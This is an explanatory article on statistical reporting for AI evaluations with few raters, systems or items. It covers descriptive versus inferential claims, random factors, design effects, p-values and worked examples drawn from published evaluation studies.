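# Descriptive and inferential reporting in AI evaluations with few raters or few systems

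## What counts as a small AI evaluation, and two ways to report one

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks that people give to an AI system to measure what it can do or how it tends to behave. In some evaluations, the tasks have an answer key and a program does the marking. In others, somebody has to judge the answers, for example by deciding whether a medical explanation is sound or whether a chatbot stayed in the character its developers wrote for it. Because this judging is slow and expensive, evaluations that depend on it often use only a few judges, a few systems, or both. The evaluators can always describe what those judges thought of those systems. Whether the results also support a statement about other judges, systems or tasks depends on how the evaluators designed the study and worded the result.

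### Raters, targets, items and trials

Suppose a hospital wants to choose among three AI assistants that answer patients' questions. Its staff script the patient's side of twenty conversations, and each assistant goes through all twenty once. Four doctors then each score all sixty transcripts from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, which yields 4 × 3 × 20 = 240 ratings.

The doctors are the *raters*, a term for any person or model that scores or judges outputs. The assistants are the *targets*, the systems, model versions or personas under evaluation. Each scripted conversation is an *item*, and one run of one target on one item is a *trial*, so the hospital has sixty trials. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines items and trials in nearly the same way in *Best Practice* (2026). The Network advises evaluators to run several trials per item because a model's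 output varies from run to run, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove random choice of words. The hospital ran one trial per item, so it cannot know how differently the same assistant would have handled the same patient a second time.

The 240 data points come from only four doctors and three assistants. Having the same four doctors score another hundred conversations would not show whether a fifth would have applied a stricter standard.

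Published studies also use few raters. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), four trained evaluators scored 60 model outputs, with three evaluators per output, for a total of 180 ratings. *PresenceBench* (2026), an exploratory test of how language models adapt to a user's state, has 599 primary ratings split across two raters, plus a second rating on 120 pairs to check agreement. Its intervals come from resampling the scenarios and conversations, so they reflect how results vary between scenarios but not how a third rater might have scored the same material. *PresenceBench* describes its endpoint as "human-referenced" rather than "human-authoritative", which seems appropriate for ratings from two people.

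### Why small evaluations are common

One reason some evaluations have few raters is that few people are qualified to do the rating. *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025) relied on two to three linguists per language for most of its text samples for this reason. The paper also examined how much extra raters would help, using machine-written text in Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad region. It repeatedly drew random groups of raters from its pool and recomputed the average scores. The 95% interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's readability was 2.60 wide with two raters and still 2.13 wide with four, and this was one of the steadier cases. Ratings of the GPT models remained unreliable even with ten linguists.

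Small panels are also customary. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of how computational linguists use human judges to assess long machine-written texts, found a median of three annotators among the papers that gave a number. Three was the most common choice (32% of those papers), followed by two (20%). Of all the papers reviewed, 23% did not give the number of annotators.

Targets are few because only a handful of companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. An evaluation that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described as large-scale covered only 22 of them. An evaluator comparing the leading developers' current flagship models may find that only five or six exist.

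Items and trials, by contrast, are limited mostly by money and time. If a doctor needs fifteen minutes per transcript, the hospital's study takes sixty hours of doctors' time. Longer tasks, such as a day's software work or a conversation that runs for weeks, reduce the number of items further. Good practice can also reduce the number used for the final result. The International Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, that evaluators who adjust prompts and settings use 70–80% of their items for that tuning and keep the rest for the final result, which leaves twenty or thirty items out of a hundred.

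### Small in which respect?

Since the limits differ, a study can be large in one factor and tiny in another, so calling it "small" tells a reader little. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, treats an evaluation as small when it has fewer than 100 items, and his software does not report any statistics below 15. Those cut-offs are sensible for a question about items, but they don't take the number of raters into account. The hospital's twenty conversations would clear the lower one whether one doctor scored them or forty did. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes a related point about AI agents in its subtitle, *More Tasks Won't (Always) Fix An Agent Leaderboard*.

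The same care applies to human comparison groups. A claim that a model "outperforms experts" is based on a sample of experts as well as a sample of questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline and what qualifications they had. It justifies this on the grounds that small samples make the baseline noisy, which it describes as a frequent problem in machine learning.

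A report should therefore state the number of raters, targets, items, and trials per item separately, because the total number of ratings alone omits the most important information. The hospital's evaluation had 4 raters, 3 targets, 20 items, and 1 trial per item.

### One result, written twice

Here are invented results for the hospital, with each doctor's average over the twenty conversations.

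| Doctor | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Average | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.3 |

A *descriptive report* covers only the raters, targets, items and trials that the evaluators observed. For assistants A and B, it could read: "On these twenty conversations, the four doctors gave assistant A an average of 4.1 and assistant B an average of 3.8. Three of the four scored A higher, and one scored them equally." This report can be wrong only if there was a mistake in recording or arithmetic, and it doesn't cover how any other doctor would score the assistants.

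An *inferential claim* goes beyond the observed data and includes a stated uncertainty: "Doctors like these, reading the same transcripts, would on average score assistant A about 0.3 points above assistant B (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 0.7; p = 0.10)." The calculation uses only the four numbers in the last column, which have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.26. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of four gives a standard error of 0.13. Multiplying that by 3.18, the standard multiplier for four observations, gives a margin of about 0.41 on either side of the mean.

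The *population* in this claim is the whole group it covers, here doctors like these four. A *confidence interval* is a range produced by a procedure with a known success rate. If many hospitals repeated the study with new doctors from the same population, and the method's assumptions held, about 95% of their intervals would contain the population's true average gap. The hospital's interval includes zero, so its data are compatible with no difference, and also with a gap more than twice the observed one.

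*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, informally defines a *p-value* as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be equal to or more extreme than its observed value. The hospital's model assumes that doctors in general see no average difference between A and B on these transcripts, that the four doctors are a random draw from that population, and that doctors' individual gaps follow a bell curve. If all of these assumptions were true, a gap at least this large relative to the disagreement among the doctors would turn up in about one study in ten.

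The calculation assumes that the assistants are equally good and that chance alone produced the result, so p = 0.10 does not mean that either assumption has a 10% probability of being true. A p-value also does not measure the size or importance of a difference. Wasserstein and Lazar note that a trivial effect can produce a small p-value when the sample is big enough, while a large effect may produce an unimpressive one when the sample is small. The second case is a common danger in small evaluations, where an evaluator may find p = 0.10 with four raters and write that the assistants "performed equally well", even though a large p-value is not evidence of equality.

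The most common fault is probably writing a sentence that is neither a description nor an inference, such as "Doctors prefer assistant A." Adding "these" before "doctors" would make it a description, and stating the uncertainty would make it an inference. In a published abstract, the first sign of this fault is often a plural noun without an article or a number, such as "experts", "users" or "language models".

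### Fixed and random factors

The inferential sentence about the hospital generalised only over doctors. In statistical terms, it treated raters as a *random factor*, meaning that the four doctors in the study stand for a larger set. It treated the assistants and the conversations as *fixed factors*, so the claim covers only the assistants and conversations tested. Whether a factor is fixed or random depends on the claim. For the claim "Assistant A gives patients more helpful answers than assistant B", the conversations would be random as well, and the interval would have to allow for other patients with other questions.

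Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, make this distinction for benchmark questions. They separate benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. They analysed 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the selection of questions, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Two evaluators could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether two models differ, using the same data, and both be right, provided they said which accuracy they meant.

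An interval for benchmark accuracy is still an inferential claim, because it estimates how the model would do on the same questions over many runs, not only in the trials that took place. It is not a *population claim*, meaning an inferential claim about raters, targets or items that were not in the study.

Evaluators usually treat targets as fixed. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) does so, with questions as the random factor, and applies the method to six models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Its conclusions apply only to those six models. The paper also reports that the random factors were specified wrongly in the first attempt, and that their specification can change which ranking claims a reader should believe.

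### Thresholds and preregistration

A *threshold* is a value, chosen by the evaluators, at which the reported verdict changes. A hospital that has to choose between two assistants might decide to buy A if it leads B by at least 0.25 points. The observed lead of 0.3 meets that threshold for the four doctors, but leaves it largely uncertain whether the lead would meet it among doctors in general, because the interval runs from well below 0.25 to well above it. The choice of threshold, and how often it will lead to a wrong decision, depend on the error rates that the evaluators can accept.

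The rule p < 0.05 is also a threshold, and a poor one to rely on alone. Wasserstein and Lazar accept that practical decisions often have to be yes or no, but they warn that a conclusion does not become true when a p-value crosses a threshold. They ask researchers to also consider the study's design, the quality of the measurements and outside evidence.

An evaluator who picks the threshold after seeing the scores can reach almost any verdict. *Preregistration*, a dated, unalterable record of the plan made before anyone sees the results, guards against this. The International Network considers it best practice in AI evaluation. It also asks evaluators to draft and approve the report of results before they start onboarding the model, which goes further than many fields do. P-values depend on such a record more than descriptions do. If evaluators run several analyses and publish only those that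 came out well, the published p-values lose their meaning, and a reader who sees only the final paper cannot tell.

### How rarely statistics appear at all

Much of the literature on AI evaluation reports no p-values. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially modified a benchmark for large language models. Twenty-nine expert reviewers coded the papers, which came from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0%, or about 71 papers, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

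Writers who repeat the figure tend to describe it too broadly. Arawjo says that 16% of papers "report any statistics", but averages are statistics, and a paper that reported only average scores would fall into the other 84%. The figure also mostly concerns automatic scoring, since only 13.0% of the benchmarks used any human ratings, and it excludes benchmarks that industry laboratories released without peer review. Coding the papers also took judgement. On 46 papers that two reviewers read independently, agreement averaged 0.52 across all the questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The 16% is itself a descriptive report, reliable enough as a rough count for those 445 papers but weaker as a claim about AI evaluation in general.

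Results reported without uncertainty estimates can still be true. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that cites the review, cautions that not every reported difference between models is noise, but many comparisons lack the analysis that a strong claim would need. Bean and colleagues concede that confidence intervals may sometimes take too many resources to compute, and ask evaluators who omit them for that reason to discuss the omission as a limitation. A paper without intervals can be sound if it limits its claims to the models and questions it tested. For evaluators who want to draw broader conclusions from a small study, Arawjo found virtually no guidance on which intervals and tests to use with fewer than 100 items.

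### The order of decisions

The International Network sets out the practical sequence of an automated evaluation, from its purpose through the protocol to the debugging of the runs, but leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. The decisions that govern interpretation have an order of their own, and most of them come before the first trial:

1. Write down the sentence that the study should support, and count the raters, targets, items and trials on which that sentence depends.
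2. Decide whether those counts, and the way the evaluators recruited or selected each factor, allow a p-value or a population claim.
3. If they do not, work out which narrower inferences remain, for instance about these targets on these items.
4. Choose any threshold, and calculate how often it would give the wrong verdict.
5. Preregister the threshold, the analysis and the exact words for each possible verdict.
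6. Run the study and write the report in the form that the earlier decisions allow.
7. Check what readers will take the verdict to mean, above all when the score carries a psychological name such as "personality" or "intelligence".

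## State the claim and count the units it depends on

Evaluators who write their main claim after seeing the scores can easily claim more than the study covers. Writing it first avoids this and shows them which counts they will need. The hospital's staff might start by writing the claim they hope to report to their management, "Assistant A gives patients more helpful answers than assistant B." They then ask, separately for raters, targets, items and trials, whether the claim covers only the ones they will test or others too.

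| Factor | If the claim covers only those tested | If the claim covers others too | Hospital's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | These four doctors found A more helpful | Doctors in general would | 4 |
| Targets | The tested versions of A and B | Later versions as well | 1 version of each |
| Items | The twenty scripted conversations | Questions that patients ask | 20 |
| Trials | The runs that took place | What A and B usually answer | 1 per item |

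The hospital's sentence covers others on raters, items and trials. It is ambiguous on targets, and adding version numbers would settle that.

If a claim covers units of a factor that were not tested, such as other raters or other systems, that factor is random, and the evaluators need several independently chosen units of it. If they have only one, the data contain no information about how much another would differ. For example, an evaluator who uses a single model as the judge cannot make a claim about judges in general, however many conversations that model scores.

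### The fixed-effect fallacy

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark described what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Language researchers would test many people on a small set of words, find a statistically significant difference, and claim a result about the language as a whole. Their statistical tests accounted for the choice of people but not the choice of words.

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman. One researcher believes that people type nouns faster than verbs, and another believes the opposite, but there is no difference. Each researcher picks some nouns and verbs at random and recruits participants. By chance, the first researcher's nouns are slightly easier to type than her verbs, while the second researcher's are slightly harder. Both find a significant difference, in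 opposite directions, and both would probably find it again with new participants. Each result is true of the words that researcher picked, but neither supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general. Recruiting more participants would only make the accidental difference between each researcher's nouns and verbs more significant.

Ball and colleagues applied this to claims about GPT-4. They asked the model how often "mango" appeared in a random list of mangoes and peaches. For lists of twenty words, it answered correctly in 48.2% of 500 trials, with a standard margin of error of about 4 points either side to account for the choice of lists. When they put the list before the question instead of after it, accuracy rose to 76.2%. When they kept the original order but replaced the fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra", it fell to 29.6%.

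Far more capable models have replaced GPT-4, so these accuracy figures are now of historical interest, but the error in reasoning doesn't depend on the model. The 500 trials support the claim "GPT-4 counts correctly 48% of the time, give or take 4 points" only for one wording and one pair of words. For a claim about counting in general, wording is a random factor, and the trials sampled only one. Ball and colleagues point out that the usual margin is then only a lower bound on the true one. Their own experiment is also limited, because its two wordings are enough to show that wording matters but too few to estimate average accuracy across all reasonable wordings. They acknowledge that the problem could be smaller, or negligible, on other tasks.

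The four factors in the table are therefore a minimum. An evaluator should also list anything else held constant in the study but not stated in the claim, such as the prompt, the instructions to raters or the program that plays the patient.

### How much each factor adds to the uncertainty

A short calculation shows how raters and items each contribute to the uncertainty of an average score. Suppose that *r* raters each score the same *i* items for one target. Every rating is the sum of four parts:

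rating = overall average + rater effect + item effect + residual

The rater effect is how far a rater tends to score above or below the average rater. The item effect is how much better or worse the target does on an item than on the average item. The residual is whatever remains, such as one doctor's dislike of a phrase in one transcript, or a moment of inattention.

When the evaluators average all *r* × *i* ratings, each rater effect appears once for every item, so the result contains the mean of *r* rater effects. In the same way, it contains the mean of *i* item effects and the mean of *r* × *i* residuals. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, has two useful properties here. The mean of *n* independent draws has a variance *n* times smaller than that of a single draw, and the variances of independent parts add up. Therefore:

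variance of the average score = rater variance / *r* + item variance / *i* + residual variance / (*r* × *i*)

The standard error is the square root of this sum. This example uses a rater variance of 0.25, an item variance of 0.25 and a residual variance of 1.0, which are plausible for a five-point scale.

| Raters | Items | Rater part | Item part | Residual part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
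| 4 | 50 | 0.0625 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 500 | 0.0625 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.0125 | 0.0050 | 0.0010 | 0.14 |

With four raters, using ten times as many items reduces the standard error only from 0.27 to 0.25. Adding more items can't bring it below 0.25, because the raters' contribution to the variance stays at 0.0625. Using twenty raters on the original fifty items roughly halves the original standard error.

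An evaluator who treats the first row's 200 ratings as independent would add the three variances to get 1.5, divide by 200 and take the square root. This gives a standard error of 0.09, a third of the correct value. The 95% margin would then be about 0.17 points either side, when it should be about 0.8. The margin is further off than the standard error because an interval that rests mainly on four raters also needs a larger multiplier than the usual 1.96.

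The same number of ratings can give a smaller standard error if more raters share the work. If twenty raters score ten items each, each of the fifty items still receives four ratings, for a total of 200. The three parts of the formula are then 0.0125, 0.0050 and 0.0050, and the standard error is 0.15. However, the evaluators have to recruit and brief twenty people.

The claim determines which terms belong in the sum. If it covers only these four raters, their effects are part of what the evaluators want to know, not a source of error, so the rater term drops out and the standard error in the first row falls to 0.10. If the claim covers only these fifty items but raters in general, the item term drops out and the standard error is still 0.26. When all raters read the same single transcript for an item, the item variance also includes the target's variation from run to run. That share stays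 in the sum unless the claim is also limited to the runs that took place. Several trials per item would let the evaluators separate run-to-run variation from differences between items.

### Comparing two targets

Most evaluations compare two systems, and usually the same raters score both. A strict rater then lowers both scores equally, and the strictness cancels when the evaluators subtract one from the other. Raters can still disagree about the size of the gap between the systems, and that disagreement does not cancel. The *rater-by-system variance* measures it and replaces the rater variance in the formula. Similarly, a measure of how much the gap differs between items replaces the item variance.

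This substitution often helps, but not always. Across the hospital's four doctors, the standard deviation was 0.26 for the gap between A and B and 0.24 for the average score of A alone. Comparing the two assistants therefore gained the hospital no precision, because its doctors disagreed mainly about how good A was and hardly at all about B.

### Items that come from the same source

The formula assumes that items are independent of each other, and often they are not. Many benchmarks contain groups of related problems, such as several questions about one passage or many versions of one exercise. Survey statisticians describe the cost of such grouping with the *design effect*, the factor by which it multiplies the variance of an average:

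design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of items per source, and the intraclass correlation *ρ* is the share of the total variance that lies between sources. If items from the same source are no more alike than items from different sources, *ρ* is 0 and the grouping does not reduce the effective number of items. *ρ* is 1 when all items from the same source give the same result, so ten items from one source provide no more information than one.

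In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. He repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from different numbers of templates and recorded how much a small mathematics model's score varied between draws. He also checked how often an ordinary 95% interval, which treats the problems as independent, contained the score on the full pool.

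| Templates | Problems from each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Intervals containing the pool score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

All four designs have 100 problems, and the ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in each. With ten templates, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only about half the time, and a reader could not have told this from the interval itself.

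Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance (*ρ* = 0.74). With ten problems per template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, so the 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. The formula implies that the standard deviation should grow by a factor of √7.7, or 2.8, but Qiu observed a factor of 3.5. The observed growth is larger because the comparison design draws 100 different templates, which uses up much of a limited pool and makes its results vary less than if the pool were unlimited.

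Grouping sometimes adds less uncertainty than this. Qiu also analysed SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from twelve software repositories, where the repository typically accounted for only 3–4% of the variance in results. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories rather than at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Evaluators therefore have to estimate *ρ* for each benchmark. Qiu found that other systems' earlier results on the same tasks were good enough for planning the evaluation of a typical new system.

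Outside data are especially useful when an evaluation has few sources. Evaluators often handle grouped data by resampling whole sources from the evaluation itself, but Qiu's intervals built this way contained the true score only 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Variance estimates from few raters are also imprecise. If four raters provide the only estimate of the rater variance, and rater effects are normally distributed, a 95% interval for that variance runs from about a third of the estimate to fourteen times the estimate. Earlier studies with larger panels of similar raters and a similar scale can supply a better estimate.

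### Raters as a source

The design effect also applies to ratings grouped by rater. In the example with four raters and fifty items, each rater contributes fifty ratings, and differences between raters account for a sixth of the total variance (0.25 out of 1.5). Each item has four ratings, and differences between items also account for a sixth. The design effect for both groupings is 1 + 49/6 + 3/6, or about 9.7, so the 200 ratings carry as much information as about 21 independent ones. Multiplying the false variance by this design effect gives exactly the same result as the earlier formula.

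Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, examined how p-values change when evaluators ignore this. They used real ratings from datasets that record who gave each one, including DICES, in which 123 people each rated all 350 conversations for safety. From these ratings they simulated comparisons between two artificial models. One reproduced the human ratings, and the other did the same but with a fraction of its responses changed at random, so a good test should find the second one worse.

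They simulated the data in two ways. The first method drew one group of raters and used it for every conversation, which preserves each person's habits. The second drew new raters for each conversation, which treats every rating as if it came from a new person. With 5,000 ratings in total and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.045 under the first method and 0.019 under the second. The second method also gave lower p-values on the other measures. Evaluators who ignore the raters' identities will therefore tend to overestimate the strength of their evidence.

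Pandita and colleagues also used a dataset of social media comments in which the same raters judged all twenty comments in a batch. When the simulation accounted for these batches, the number of ratings needed for a significant result rose two- to fivefold, depending on the measure. Those multiples are approximate because they tried only a few totals, such as 500, 1,000 and 2,500 ratings. The models were also artificial, with errors added at random, and raters may notice the differences between two real models more or less consistently.

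Readers of published work can check whether the data identify the raters. Pandita and colleagues note that many datasets don't. Without an identifier for each rater, nobody can calculate rater variance afterwards, and any published interval must either ignore it or assume a value.

### A study in which all four raters agreed

In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), Li, Mo and colleagues built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-5 model that conducts hearing consultations in Chinese and English. They compared it with 17 practising audiologists on 58 simulated cases. For each case, the assistant and one of the audiologists separately questioned the same AI-played patient by text. Four practising audiologists then scored the transcripts without knowing which came from the AI. Some of the four had also contributed human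 consultations, but none scored their own. Each transcript received ratings from two of the four, for a total of 232 ratings.

The AI scored higher on average in all 58 cases. The mean gap was 1.35 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 1.54. All four raters preferred the AI, and the p-value for each was below one in ten million.

| Rater | Cases | Average for AI | Average for humans | Gap | p-value |
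|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 28 | 4.81 | 3.62 | 1.19 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| R2 | 30 | 4.01 | 3.37 | 0.64 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| R3 | 26 | 4.77 | 2.43 | 2.34 | 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| R4 | 31 | 3.74 | 2.37 | 1.38 | 6.5 × 10⁻¹³ |

The second column shows that each test covers one rater and treats that rater's 26 to 31 cases as the sample. The value for R2 means that, if R2 saw no average difference across cases like these, a gap this consistent would turn up in fewer than one study in ten million. That is excellent evidence about how R2 would score further cases of the same kind, but not about how a fifth audiologist would score them. Having four such p-values doesn't provide that evidence either, because each is calculated from a single rater's scores.

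The column of gaps gives the evidence about other raters. R4 scored both the AI and the humans more than a point lower than R1 did, but their gaps are similar because strictness cancels. R2 and R3, with gaps of 0.64 and 2.34, illustrate the rater-by-system variance. The four gaps have a mean of 1.39 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the standard error is 0.35. The method the hospital used for its four doctors gives a p-value of 0.03 and a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 2.5, which is nearly six times as wide as the published one. A test that used only the direction of each rater's preference could not give a p-value below 0.125.

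Even the wider interval is only a rough guide, because it treats the four raters as a random draw from a population of audiologists, which they were not. The raters also scored different sets of cases, and R3, who saw the largest gap, scored only the Chinese ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge they cannot tell whether R3 was unusually severe or, as a native speaker, more sensitive to the quality of the consultations. Without R3, the gap on Chinese cases falls from 1.75 to about 1.3.

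The researchers conclude that their main finding is "robust to rater identity", citing the individual results and a gap that stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 when they left out each rater in turn. This shows that no single rater was responsible for the result. They are more accurate elsewhere, when they write that generalising to other groups of raters "would benefit from independent replication". Most audiologists who used the same scoring sheet would probably also prefer the AI's transcripts, since all four raters did, each by more than half a point. But that judgement is based on only four people, and p-values with seven or more zeros make it look stronger than it is.

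Another test in the paper treats ratings as independent. Li and colleagues counted 115 occasions on which one rater had scored both consultations for a case. The rater favored the AI in 107 of them, and a test on the direction of these preferences gave a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. This test requires independent observations, though not normally distributed ones, and these 115 came from four raters and 58 cases.

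The title also makes a claim about human audiologists, so the number of audiologists matters too. The 58 human consultations came from 17 people, about 3.4 each. The main analysis treats the cases as independent, although two consultations by the same audiologist are probably more alike than two by different ones. If half the variance in the gap were between audiologists, the design effect would be 1 + 2.4 × 0.5 = 2.2, and the interval would be about 1.5 times as wide. The conclusion would still hold with a gap this large, but it might not with a smaller one.

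### Intervals that are conditional on the raters

Evaluators whose raters are few, or do not represent any larger group, can still publish an interval that accounts only for the choice of items, as long as they tell the reader. Lin (2026) does so when describing the statistics in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*. In that study, 880 raters rated 189 interviews for symptoms of depression. Each rater was one of eleven language models combined with a particular wording of the instructions, an answer format and a few other settings. Lin compared the ratings with the participants' own answers to a questionnaire.

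Among the 540 raters that ranked participants reasonably well, two raters picked at random gave opposite screening decisions for 40% of participants on average. Lin gives a 95% interval of 39–42%, which he labels "raters fixed" and obtained by resampling the participants while keeping the same raters. He states that his headline intervals are "therefore conditional on the raters", meaning that they describe how the result might change with other participants, but not with other raters.

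In Lin's other results, the average disagreement was 44% across all 880 raters but 12% among the 75 that met a stricter standard of accuracy. The second figure is far outside the interval of 39–42%, which was not meant to cover a different choice of raters. In an analysis of the symptom scores, the choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance, while stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. Reporting an interval without stating that it held the raters fixed would have hidden the largest source of variation that Lin found.

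For a claim about language models in general, the relevant count is closer to eleven, the number of models, than to 880, and the eleven models came from only six developers. Lin chose models whose files were already on his workstation, and he describes his set of raters as finite and deliberately broad, so it is not a random sample. Holding the raters fixed was therefore reasonable. The audiologist study could describe its main interval in the same way: "For these four raters, the average gap on cases like these was 1.35 points (95% interval 1.15 to 1.54, conditional on the raters)."

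## Decide whether a p-value or a population claim is available

Every p-value requires something to vary by chance. So does an interval that holds the raters fixed, but the variation must then come from another source, such as the choice of items. Evaluators can get chance variation by drawing raters or items at random from a larger set, by randomly assigning raters to transcripts, or by running a model several times with randomly sampled outputs. A population claim also requires the units to come from that population. Statistical software reports a p-value whether or not these conditions are met, so evaluators have to decide when to leave it out.

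### Raters or models chosen for convenience

The hospital's four doctors may have been a convenience sample, chosen because they were available. Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, discuss such samples in criminal justice research. They point out that the usual formulas for standard errors assume random sampling, so anyone who applies them to a convenience sample is making a factual claim about how the data arose.

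Berk and Freedman give the example of a survey of the women living in one shelter for victims of spouse abuse. The researcher can simply describe those women. To generalize beyond them, she could treat them as a random sample of everyone who stayed in the area's shelters over the past year, but admissions vary with the season, and staff change their policies after a bad experience. Or she could imagine a population from which these women would be a random sample. Berk and Freedman comment that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary," and the reasoning is circular because it defines the population by assuming that the sample is random.

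The hospital has the same problem, because doctors who volunteer to read AI transcripts may like AI more than their colleagues do. A standard error measures how much results vary between random samples, so it doesn't include this bias. Recruiting twenty volunteers instead of four would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

According to Sterba (2009), the methodologists Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell held that nonrandom sampling rules out statistical inference from a sample to a population. Applied literally, this would remove population claims from nearly every evaluation with human raters. A milder rule is to make the claim explicitly conditional ("if these four raters were a random draw from the hospital's doctors") and drop it when the evaluators can't defend the condition.

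The same objection applies to models chosen because they were cheap or easy to access. An average over them describes those models, and a p-value does not make it a finding about language models in general.

### All the models there are

Sometimes evaluators have tested every model their question covers. Berk, Western and Weiss (1995) called the equivalent situation in sociology an *apparent population*, where the data in hand are all that exist and nobody could collect more even in principle.

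Suppose an evaluator tests all six current flagship models and finds that the three with open weights score five points lower on average. Because no flagship model was left out, sampling models adds no uncertainty to this difference. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) make the same point in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, using data on all fifty US states. If a researcher asks only how an average differs between two groups of states, the answer is known with certainty and its standard error should be zero.

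Their formulas also apply when evaluators test most of a small population. If *N* units are chosen at random from a group of *n*, the formulas multiply the variance of the group's estimated average by (1 − *N*/*n*). Testing five of six models reduces the variance to a sixth of its usual value and the standard error to about 41%, and testing all six reduces both to zero.

Testing all of today's models removes only the uncertainty from the choice of models. Each model's score still depends on the items and on how the model happened to answer in that run. The results also don't support a claim about next year's models, because none of them were sampled.

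### Units that depend on one another

Dependence can also arise without grouped items, when one judgement influences the next. Berk and Freedman simulated a modest case in which a probation officer who has just cited someone for a breach has a 50% chance of citing the next person, and otherwise a 10% chance. For 100 cases with 17 citations, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0.038, but the correct value is 0.058. In a second simulation, the officer compared each case with one of the previous four. The correct standard error rose to 0.062, although the correlation between neighbouring cases was only about 0.12, which an analyst could easily miss. A rater who has just read a dangerous answer and scrutinises the next one more closely would create the same kind of dependence.

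Evaluators can correct for dependence between items when they know which items belong together and have many groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) does this with results from Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage. The correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Berk and Freedman distrust such adjustments for dependence because they work only under restrictive assumptions. Their doubts seem excessive for questions that share a passage, because the grouping is visible, but justified for models. Developers train models on overlapping data, and some use the output of a rival's model as training data. Six models could provide as much information as six independent ones or only as much as two, and six scores are too few to tell which. An evaluator who can't specify the dependence should omit the p-value.

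### Analyses chosen after seeing the scores

A p-value assumes one planned analysis. If an evaluator tries five independent analyses on data with no real effect, the probability that at least one gives p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The strongest of the five results may still be worth describing, but the evaluator should not report its p-value as if it came from the only test.

Choosing results because they crossed a threshold also biases effect sizes, as Amrhein, Trafimow and Greenland (2019) warn in *Inferential Statistics as Descriptive Statistics*. In the hospital's study, the doctors disagreed enough that the average gap would have had to reach about 0.41 points for p < 0.05. If the true gap is 0.3 points and hospitals publish only significant results, readers will mostly see exaggerated gaps.

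### Too few units for any result to count

A study can be so small that even a perfect result fails the evaluators' threshold. They can work this out in advance.

The *sign test* uses only the direction of each rater's preference. If raters in general have no preference, each is equally likely to favor A or B, so all four favor A with probability (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. A two-sided test also counts unanimity for B, which doubles the p-value to 0.125. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625 with five raters and 0.031 with six.

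A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, such as the same models ordered by size and by score. If size and score are unrelated, every order of the scores is equally likely. Three models have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, so a perfect match in the predicted direction has a one-sided p-value of 1/6, or 0.167.

| Number of units | Unanimous raters, two-sided p | Perfect ranking of models, one-sided p | Multiplier for a 95% t interval |
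|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.042 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.008 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.001 | 2.6 |

One of the hospital's four doctors scored the assistants equally. The usual sign test discards ties, so it uses only three raters and gives p = 0.25.

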